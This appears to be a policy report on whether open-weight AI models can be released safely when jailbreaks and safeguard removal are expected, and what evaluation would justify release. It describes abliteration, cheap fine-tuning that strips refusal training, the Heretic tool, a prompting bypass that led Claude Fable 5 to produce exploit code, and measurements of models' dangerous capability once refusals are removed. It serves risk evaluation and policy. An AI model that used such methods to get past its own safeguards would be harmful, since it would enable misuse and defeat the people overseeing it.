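# Whether open-weight AI models can be released safely when jailbreaks are expected, and what evaluation would justify release

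## What does releasing a model's weights give away?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released such models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface. Most developers, open or closed, train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a network. Every model sometimes fails to refuse. Users who download an open model's weights can also remove its refusals altogether, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

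### Weights and openness

A language model consists of a design for a very large calculation and the numbers that fill it in, called weights. The weights produce gibberish at first, and training adjusts them over trillions of fragments of text until the calculation gives useful output. The trained weights hold what the model has learned.

Weights are easy to copy. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two open-weight models the company released in August 2025 has about 117 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes. It fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, and anyone can download the result for the cost of the bandwidth.

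Some open-weight models are too large to run on any home computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, treats that size as a logistical barrier, not a safety property, because anyone who can host the model can offer it to others as a service.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to come with its parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Most "open" releases don't meet these requirements.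 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under a restrictive licence.

Withholding a model's training data and code limits misuse less than one might expect, because a person needs them to rebuild the model from scratch but needs only the weights to change how it behaves. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

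### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop harmful use, can be in a model's weights or in the service around it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model from June 2026 with strong hacking abilities, had both kinds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training that taught the model to decline dangerous requests, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block the answer if it looks harmful. The company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that an attacker who got slightly past the blocking threshold would still get nothing dangerous. Its staff also searched past use for patterns of misuse. To do this, the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

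The table shows what happens to each kind of safeguard when someone runs a model's weights on their own hardware.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Comes with the file, and works until someone bypasses or removes it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Comes with the file |
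| Input and output filters | Separate software on the host's servers | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Monitoring and stored records | The host's servers | Absent |
| Rate limits, identity checks, account bans | The host's account system | Absent |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think it is valuable for developers to publish filters alongside the weights, but they add that a user who controls the model can trivially switch the filters off. OpenAI accordingly warns that some businesses building on its open-weight models will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted products. A company that does this gives its customers something much like a closed model. Its safeguards don't constrain someone who downloads the weights directly, because that person chooses what software to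 run around them.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is about right for filters and account bans, but it goes a little too far for refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to tamper with a model. Refusals still work for those users, so the worry is about the few who are highly motivated.

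### Three ways past a refusal

A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model's weights. Closed models are vulnerable too, but someone attacking a hosted service has to get past its filters as well as the model, and each failed attempt may draw attention to their account. An attacker running an open-weight model on private hardware can try as often as the machine allows, with nobody monitoring them. Successful attacks may also work on similar closed models, so malicious actors can use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in those models.

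**Safeguard removal** changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. This can be done by fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, or by editing the weights directly, which is known as abliteration. The user then no longer needs a jailbreak and can share the altered copy with people who could not have made it. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals, and it is uncertain whether removal works on the largest models. Özcan and colleagues report that users sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often miss the change.

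**Further training for a harmful purpose** is meant to teach the model more or make it better at a particular harmful task, whereas jailbreaking it or removing its refusals gives access to what it already knows. In image generation, for example, Casper and colleagues record that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Testing a model before release by removing its refusals and asking dangerous questions therefore shows what it can do on the day of release, but not what a capable team could train it to do afterwards.

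Closed models can be tampered with too. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to undo safety training. But the company runs the training job, so it can inspect the data, test the result and cut off the customer. Nobody has this oversight of a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make the work laborious. A model's post-jailbreak form is how it behaves once someone has bypassed or removed its refusals, and a developer who releases weights has to expect that some users will have the model in that form.

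### What a developer can and cannot take back

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind much of ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Four months later it published gpt-oss-120b, which by early 2026 was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the repository Hugging Face alone. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and note that OpenAI could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b if it had shown a comparable fault.

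Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government issued an export-control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source familiar with the company told Fortune that officials had given it 90 minutes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

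Whether the bypass justified any of this is open to dispute. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. This is a company's account of its own product, though it names the models it compared. The episode does show how much a developer can do while it still hosts the model. Anthropic stopped all use on the day of the order. Over the next two weeks or so, it trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raises more false alarms on routine programming work. Every returning user got the new classifier whether they wanted it or not. Because the classifier is a filter around the model, users with their own copies of an open-weight model could have ignored the same fix.

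Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. During those eleven days, the company could have done what Anthropic did. Since then, it has been able to patch or shut down only its own service.

Partial remedies exist. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which makes it harder for casual users to get, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Stolen closed weights would be just as hard to recover, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

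### Why developers release weights anyway

The power to withdraw a model also has drawbacks. Anthropic objected that the June order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding. A business running downloaded weights on its own machines cannot lose its model overnight in that way, and this independence is a large part of the case for open weights.

By August 2026, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's site supporting open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let firms and universities build on advanced models without paying to train one, increase competition, and leave customers in control of their own data. They also expect open weights to help defenders against cyberattacks. Developers can adapt an open-weight model to a minority language or to medical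 note-taking, and hospitals or law firms can keep sensitive records off other people's servers. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the company published shortly after releasing two open-weight models, describes safe open-weight models as public goods.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not sign the letter, but in July 2026 he used the same phrase for open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. He opposes a ban on open weights and wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Neither side disputes that release is permanent or objects to publishing a harmless model.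 They disagree about how likely a powerful open model is to help attackers more than defenders, and about how much a developer should have to show before publishing one.

That disagreement has become urgent because open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag at only several months. Kimi K3's near-frontier performance set off the July dispute, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some developers have already become more cautious. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before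 releasing them.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore expect jailbreaks, and it can neither prevent tampering nor withdraw the weights later. One response is to ignore the model's refusals and ask whether its risks would be acceptable without them. Testers then have to find the worst the model could be made to do, in less time than future attackers will have, and someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable when other models and tools already supply some of it. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, few developers yet test their open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, in which a tester trains the model for harm as an attacker would, and nobody has a rigorous way to estimate the worst case. The safety of open weights depends on whether any feasible evaluation could justify an irreversible release.

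## How quickly do safeguards come off after release?

Removing a model's refusals was already cheap in 2023, and it is now fast enough that an altered copy could appear on the day a model comes out. A developer could rely on refusals for at least a while after release if removing them were slow, expensive or ruinous to the model's abilities.

### From $200 to ten minutes

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, the 70-billion-parameter version was the most capable open-weight model, and Meta had put a lot of work into training the chat version to refuse harmful requests. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid that training with one graphics processor and less than $200. They then gave both the original and the altered model 783 harmful requests, on subjects such as hacking, weapons and harassment. The original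 refused 744 (95 percent) and the altered model refused five, including refusals that an automatic check missed and a human reader found.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, an earlier post with almost the same title, reports that one engineer did most of the work. The researchers kept the altered model and the exact method private, but other people were already sharing versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any task. Meta had described its safety training and red-teaming in detail but had not discussed the risk that users would undo the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

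The price soon fell much further. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used standard fine-tuning tools to remove the refusals from Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. The 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on one rented processor and cost less than $2.50. The 8-billion-parameter model took five minutes, or half an hour on a free online service. Volkov estimates that the same kind of job took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

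Abliteration needs no training run, but until late 2025 it required a working knowledge of a model's internals, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of how altered models spread. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates the job. In May 2026, the Financial Times used it to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware (reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*).

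The newspaper tested altered models together with Alice, an AI security company. The altered Llama answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack on a crowded room, wrote code for stealing card details and produced stories of child sexual abuse. The altered models no longer refused these requests, but the article does not report whether their technical answers were correct or would have helped anyone carry out an attack. Google did not dispute that its models can be altered, and called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

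Removing safeguards can take minutes, but an altered copy may take longer to reach the public. Volkov records that 20 days passed before someone published a high-quality altered version of Llama 3 70B. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release in 2026. This is his own account, but his tool is fast enough to make it plausible.

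Newer models' safeguards are not reliably harder to remove. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited five older models and a newer counterpart of each to stop them refusing harmful requests, using several methods and the same limited number of attempts. An AI judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. The results depended on the model and the method. Gemma 4 refused about 90 percent of the requests after the least effective edit, as many as before editing, but only 0.6 percent after the most effective one.

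Young tested eight copies that members of the public had edited, and four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model. His best edit of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 still refused 14 percent of the requests, whereas a copy that someone had already published refused 1.4 percent. A developer who tries one removal method and finds that the model still refuses has therefore learned little about what will happen after release.

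### One person's work serves everyone

Once one person has removed a model's safeguards, others only have to download the result. Volkov's approach produces an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3 to turn off its refusals immediately. People also publish whole altered models, which others compress to run on ordinary computers.

Several counts give an idea of the scale. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face and sorted the results with an AI model. An NPR report from May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, gives the number of models that Hugging Face lists as abliterated. That month, Weidmann gave the Financial Times figures for his own tool. A later, much higher download figure, also from Weidmann, appears in HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, which summarizes a German news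 report on his death in November.

| Count | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original altered models on Hugging Face, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 | 10a Labs |
| Compressed copies of altered models, same period | 8,164 | 10a Labs |
| Models listed as abliterated on Hugging Face, May 2026 | Over 6,000, against about 600 in 2024 | WXXI News |
| Models made with Heretic, by May 2026 | Over 3,500 | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
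| Downloads of models made with Heretic, by May 2026 | 13 million | Weidmann, in The Irish Times |
| Downloads of such models on Hugging Face alone, by November 2026 | Over 100 million | Weidmann, in HeadTopics |

These counts overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. Two of them come to about 3,500 only by coincidence. 10a Labs counted models altered by any method and left out compressed copies, while Weidmann counted only models made with his tool, Heretic. The 10a Labs data imply that people had made roughly 800 models with Heretic by early March, excluding compressed copies. Weidmann's total may include compressed copies, models from later in the spring, or models that the search missed.

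Even so, the number of original altered models published each month clearly grew, from about 89 before Heretic came out to about 338 in the four and a half months afterwards. Heretic accounted for just over half of the new models in early 2026, so it explains much of the increase, though output from other methods seems to have grown too.

Copying makes altered models very hard to withdraw. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 altered models. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies remained elsewhere. 10a Labs concludes that taking down an original does little to reduce supply. Acting against the people who compress and republish models might do more, because three accounts made 52 percent of the copies, but others could take over their work.

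Convenience may matter more than the number of altered models. 10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs built on these models. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the rise began before Heretic existed. 10a Labs links the rise to the growth of Ollama, a service that lets people download and run a model with little effort. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43 percent of the programs, while only 14 percent refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

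### What removal costs the model

In most tests so far, removing a model's refusals has done little damage to its abilities. Greater damage would make an altered model less worrying. The altered Llama 2 scored one percentage point higher than the original on each of two general tests, a difference too small to mean much. Volkov likewise found minimal loss on exam-style multiple-choice questions.

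Multiple-choice tests can miss some kinds of damage. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) treats maths word problems as a more sensitive check, because an error in one step can make the final answer wrong. Young tested maths, knowledge, instruction-following and programming. Across 42 altered models, the change in average score ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. The public copies that refused less than Young's own stayed within about one point of the originals.

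A badly chosen edit can lower a model's test scores far more. In a separate experiment, Young changed one of his methods to remove more of Gemma 4's refusals, and the model's average score fell by 21 points and its score on one programming test by 53. This loss was avoidable, since the edit that left Gemma 4 refusing only 0.6 percent of harmful requests lowered its average score by no more than 4.2 points. Someone altering a model can test several versions and publish the best.

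There is less evidence on the specialised skills that matter most for serious misuse. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compares the original Llama 3.3 70B with an abliterated copy on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. Abliteration lowered the score slightly, from 0.87 to 0.81, while a version with further training scored 1.41.

A model's willingness to answer harmful requests is also a poor guide to the quality of its answers. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek's R1. One version refused only 1.7 percent of harmful requests, and an automatic grader gave it a harmfulness score of over 93 percent. But when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the quality had dropped significantly. They instead reported a version that scored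 over 80 percent and typically gave detailed answers.

Removing a model's refusals does not make it more skilled. Young cites an experiment in which doing so raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent, but its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

None of these studies measured how much ability an open-weight model above about 70 billion parameters loses when its safeguards are removed. Young's largest models had about 32 billion, and he tested them with their extended reasoning switched off. The loss is therefore less certain for the largest models, especially on long tasks where small errors could build up.

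### What the numbers leave open

A hundred million downloads may represent fewer than a hundred million users, because one person may download several versions of a model and an automated system may fetch the same one repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face's download history, used internal data with duplicates removed because the public counts are less precise. The counts of altered models have errors in both directions. 10a Labs did not check its AI classifier against human judgement, so some entries may be wrong, and it did not search private collections or other hosting sites such as China's ModelScope.

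Nobody knows how many of these copies people use for harm, because developers cannot monitor downloaded models. NPR's evidence is anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither case shows that an altered model made a crime possible.

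Altered models have legitimate uses too. Security researchers use them to test defences, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Some people probably want fewer needless refusals, since 41 of Young's 42 altered models also refused fewer harmless requests than the originals did.

10a Labs comes closest to measuring intent. It classed 411 of the 1,643 programs it found on GitHub, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. These figures cover what people built in public, not how often anyone used the programs or whether they worked. Tools that criminals keep private would not appear in the figures.

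It is also unclear how many people can run the most capable altered models. About 41 percent of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The largest models are too big for home computers, but a company can host one and sell access. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model, through a web browser. Customers don't need powerful hardware, but they give up the privacy of running a model themselves. When SC Media reported on the company, it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

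## Should a model be judged in its post-jailbreak form?

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the harm a release could do by reporting how often the model refuses dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, see a key flaw in this. A refusal rate describes the version that the developer publishes, and a determined attacker may use a different one. Wallace and colleagues work at OpenAI, which tested altered forms of gpt-oss before deciding to release it. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

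1. Someone will remove the model's safeguards.
2. The developer cannot undo the release.
3. The harm a model can do depends on what people can make its weights do.
4. The developer is therefore in effect releasing the stripped model, and should judge the release by what that model can do.

### How well the premises hold

There is strong evidence that someone will remove a model's refusals. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and tampered with all of them, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Some developers report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues found that the best last only several hundred steps when outside teams attack them. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker minutes and cost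 tens of dollars. The assumption that safeguards will be removed is weaker when a model never learned the dangerous knowledge, because an attacker has to supply it.

A developer cannot undo a release, so it has to consider future techniques as well as present ones. Casper and colleagues note that a little extra training and longer reasoning have raised some models' abilities well above what was advertised. Weights published today may therefore prove more capable than any test showed before release.

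Harm depends on more than what the weights can do. A model that finds software flaws, for example, does less damage if companies patch their systems quickly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes into account where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. On capability, it supports the post-jailbreak argument, because it tells developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights through fine-tuning rather than how the model behaves on release.

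A model's abilities once its safeguards are removed limit how much harm its release can add, and conditions outside the model determine how much of that harm occurs. A developer needs to know both, and can learn little about either from the refusal rate.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that the argument singles out open weights unfairly, since fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from closed models too. *Jailbreak-Tuning* treats the same weakness as a reason to be stricter with both. It concludes that releasing any model that users can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable and will serve any malicious purpose. This seems the better conclusion, so a company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model should also test that model with its safeguards removed.

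### Three meanings of "post-jailbreak"

A developer who reports testing a model "without safeguards" may have tested a jailbroken model, a helpful-only variant, or a version that testers had trained to be dangerous. These tests can give very different results.

A jailbreak does not change a model's weights, but it may make the model less capable as well as less likely to refuse. Researchers call this loss of capability the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks made a model up to 91 percent less useful while others caused no loss, and that the loss also occurred in larger Llama models.

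A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger models did lose less capability when jailbroken. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on Claude models, using five sets of biology and other science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1 percent of its score on average, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 7.7 percent. With the most effective jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only 2 percent.

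Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, but the loss may still be large on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average. A test under jailbreaks could therefore make an open-weight model look safer than it is, because an attacker who has the weights can remove the refusals and avoid the loss.

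Testing a helpful-only variant gives a better idea of the knowledge already in the model. OpenAI trained one from gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and matched the original model's score on a test of graduate-level science. Thinking Machines Lab did the same with its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, and found that the helpful-only variants gave no uplift on weapons and hacking tasks beyond that of existing open-weight models.

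Malicious fine-tuning goes further by trying to make the model better at the dangerous task. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-answer biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to comply, search the web and solve specialist biology problems, it scored above human experts on the same set, but below them on other biology tests. OpenAI attributes the model's gains partly to its no longer refusing and partly to greater skill.

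### What an attacker can reach on a given budget

The three forms of the model differ in what they cost to produce, so cost offers a way to compare them. Let a modification *m* be anything a person might do to get more out of a model, such as using a jailbreak, changing the weights or adding tools. Using the model exactly as released counts as a modification that costs nothing. If *c(m)* is the dangerous capability that results and *k(m)* is the cost, the capability reachable at budget *b* is:

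*C(b)* = the maximum of *c(m)* over all *m* with *k(m)* ≤ *b*

*C(b)* is the highest capability that any modification costing at most *b* can produce. It can never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget covers every modification that a smaller one does. A botched edit doesn't lower it, since an attacker can discard the damaged copy and try again. Testers can try only some of the possible modifications, so their best result is only a lower bound on *C(b)*, and a cleverer attacker may do better.

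Tse and colleagues sort possible attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools, and don't change the weights. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

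To illustrate the definition with invented figures, suppose a model as released scores 5 out of 100 on a test of dangerous capability because it refuses most of the questions. Its developer considers any score above 50 unacceptable.

| Attacker | Tier | Budget | Best modification within budget | *C(b)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Ordinary user | $50 | Published jailbreak, $10 | 30 |
| Skilled developer | Skilled developer | $1,000 | Removing the refusals, $200 | 40 |
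| Funded team | Professional team | $100,000 | Specialist training and tools, $50,000 | 55 |
| State programme | Well-resourced actor | $5 million | Much longer specialist training, $2 million | 70 |

The developer would approve this model if it tested either the released version or a helpful-only variant, which scores 40, but would reject it if it tested what a funded team could do.

If the funded team publishes its version, the novice can download it for almost nothing, and the capability within reach of a $50 budget rises from 30 to 55. The novice stays at 55 if the state programme keeps its own version secret. A novice's capability therefore depends less on the novice's own budget than on the budget of the most capable group willing to share its work. Tse and colleagues argue more generally that the interaction between the tiers matters more than any one tier.

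Developers have made very different assumptions about the attacker. OpenAI assumed a technical expert who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test malicious fine-tuning. The assumption is probably true of most malicious users, but it doesn't justify leaving out the test, because a non-expert can download a model that an expert has fine-tuned.

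Leaving out malicious fine-tuning also made Meta's results harder to interpret. Meta judged its model by comparing it with other open-weight models, and found that one of them, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice on a hacking exercise instead of attempting it. Refusals may therefore have lowered one of the scores Meta used for comparison. Meta acknowledges that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning and plans to add it.

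Describing an attacker by a single sum of money is a simplification. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A wealthy group with no biologists may be less dangerous than a poorer one with several. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker before they run any tests, so that they can't choose a convenient one once they know the results. Medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance for a similar reason.

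How *C(b)* rises with the budget is still largely unknown. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* calls the relationship between resources and risk poorly understood and offers funding to study how safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning and, where they could, by abliteration.

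No public test contains realistic requests for help with weapons along with expert answers, and publishing one would be dangerous. The researchers therefore measured knowledge and willingness separately. They tested knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking, using a scoring method that worked even if the model would have refused to answer. They tested willingness by asking 1,111 openly harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and having an AI judge decide whether the model complied. They then multiplied the two rates. A model that answers 80 percent of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with half of the harmful requests has an "effective dangerous capability" of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

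The table shows the biology results before and after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance rates, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded values.

| Model (parameters) | Compliance before | Compliance after | Effective capability before | Effective capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
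| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
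| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. That is the overall trend, but the gap dips for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which complied unusually often to begin with, and levels off between the two largest Qwen models.

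The Llama results most clearly support judging a model with its safeguards removed. With safeguards on, the smallest and largest models look about equally safe, with scores of 0.01 and 0.03. But accuracy on the biology questions rose from 57 percent in the smallest model to 85 percent in the largest, and fine-tuning left that knowledge almost unchanged. A developer who tested only the released versions would have missed that the danger grew with model size.

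For a release decision, however, a model's capability after its safeguards are removed matters more than the size of the gap. The Qwen gap widened largely because the bigger models refused more often before the researchers altered them. A model that never refused anything would have no gap and could still be very dangerous.

Abliteration often produced an even more compliant model. It raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to 99 percent compliance on the biology requests, with no loss in the quality of its answers to trivia questions. Fine-tuning usually lowered that quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, but larger models lost less, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama fell only from 97 to 92 percent. The researchers could not make a good abliterated version of that model, but their fine-tuned version is some evidence that removing a very large model's safeguards need not ruin it.

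Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. After the researchers fine-tuned the largest Llama on 50 examples with safe answers, it complied with 60 percent of the harmful biology requests, up from 3 percent.

These numbers are a rough proxy for danger. A model with no relevant knowledge that always complied would still score 0.25 by guessing at random on four-option questions. A model may also answer harmless questions about viruses well and still give poor advice on making a weapon. The results cover only two model families, both now old, with ordinary refusal training. The figures probably understate what a professional team could achieve, because the researchers tried to remove refusals, not to teach dangerous skills.

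### Objections to judging the stripped model

Most people will never remove a model's refusals, and refusals deter casual users. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and refusals stop 950 of them. That prevents most of the harm if they are all small-time scammers, but the remaining 50 are far too many if any one of them could use the model to cause mass casualties. An evaluation should therefore give refusals some credit against common, limited harms but very little against catastrophic ones, especially when the 50 can share a copy without refusals with the other 950.

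Cost is a more serious obstacle for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which Forkast describes as a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This is a good reason to include the cost of running a model in *k(m)*, but that cost may not stay high. A company that hosts an altered model can spread the cost over many customers, and if computing gets cheaper, *C(b)* will rise for every budget even though the weights stay the same.

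Many people use open-weight models through businesses that keep the refusals and add filters. For everyday risks, such as bad advice to someone in distress, the version the public uses is the right one to test. Consistent with this, Thinking Machines Lab tested both forms of Inkling. Outside testers examined how the released model treated vulnerable users, and the company used the helpful-only variants to test for weapons and hacking risks. Both forms matter, but a release should still be judged by how the model behaves with its refusals removed, because good behaviour in ordinary use cannot make up for a catastrophic ability that anyone could unlock.

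The hardest objection to answer is that a worst-case standard might forbid almost every useful release. An attacker with a large enough budget *b* could train a dangerous model from scratch, so any set of weights would fail at that budget. Evaluators also cannot prove that harm is impossible. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule that required certainty would block capable models, both open and closed.

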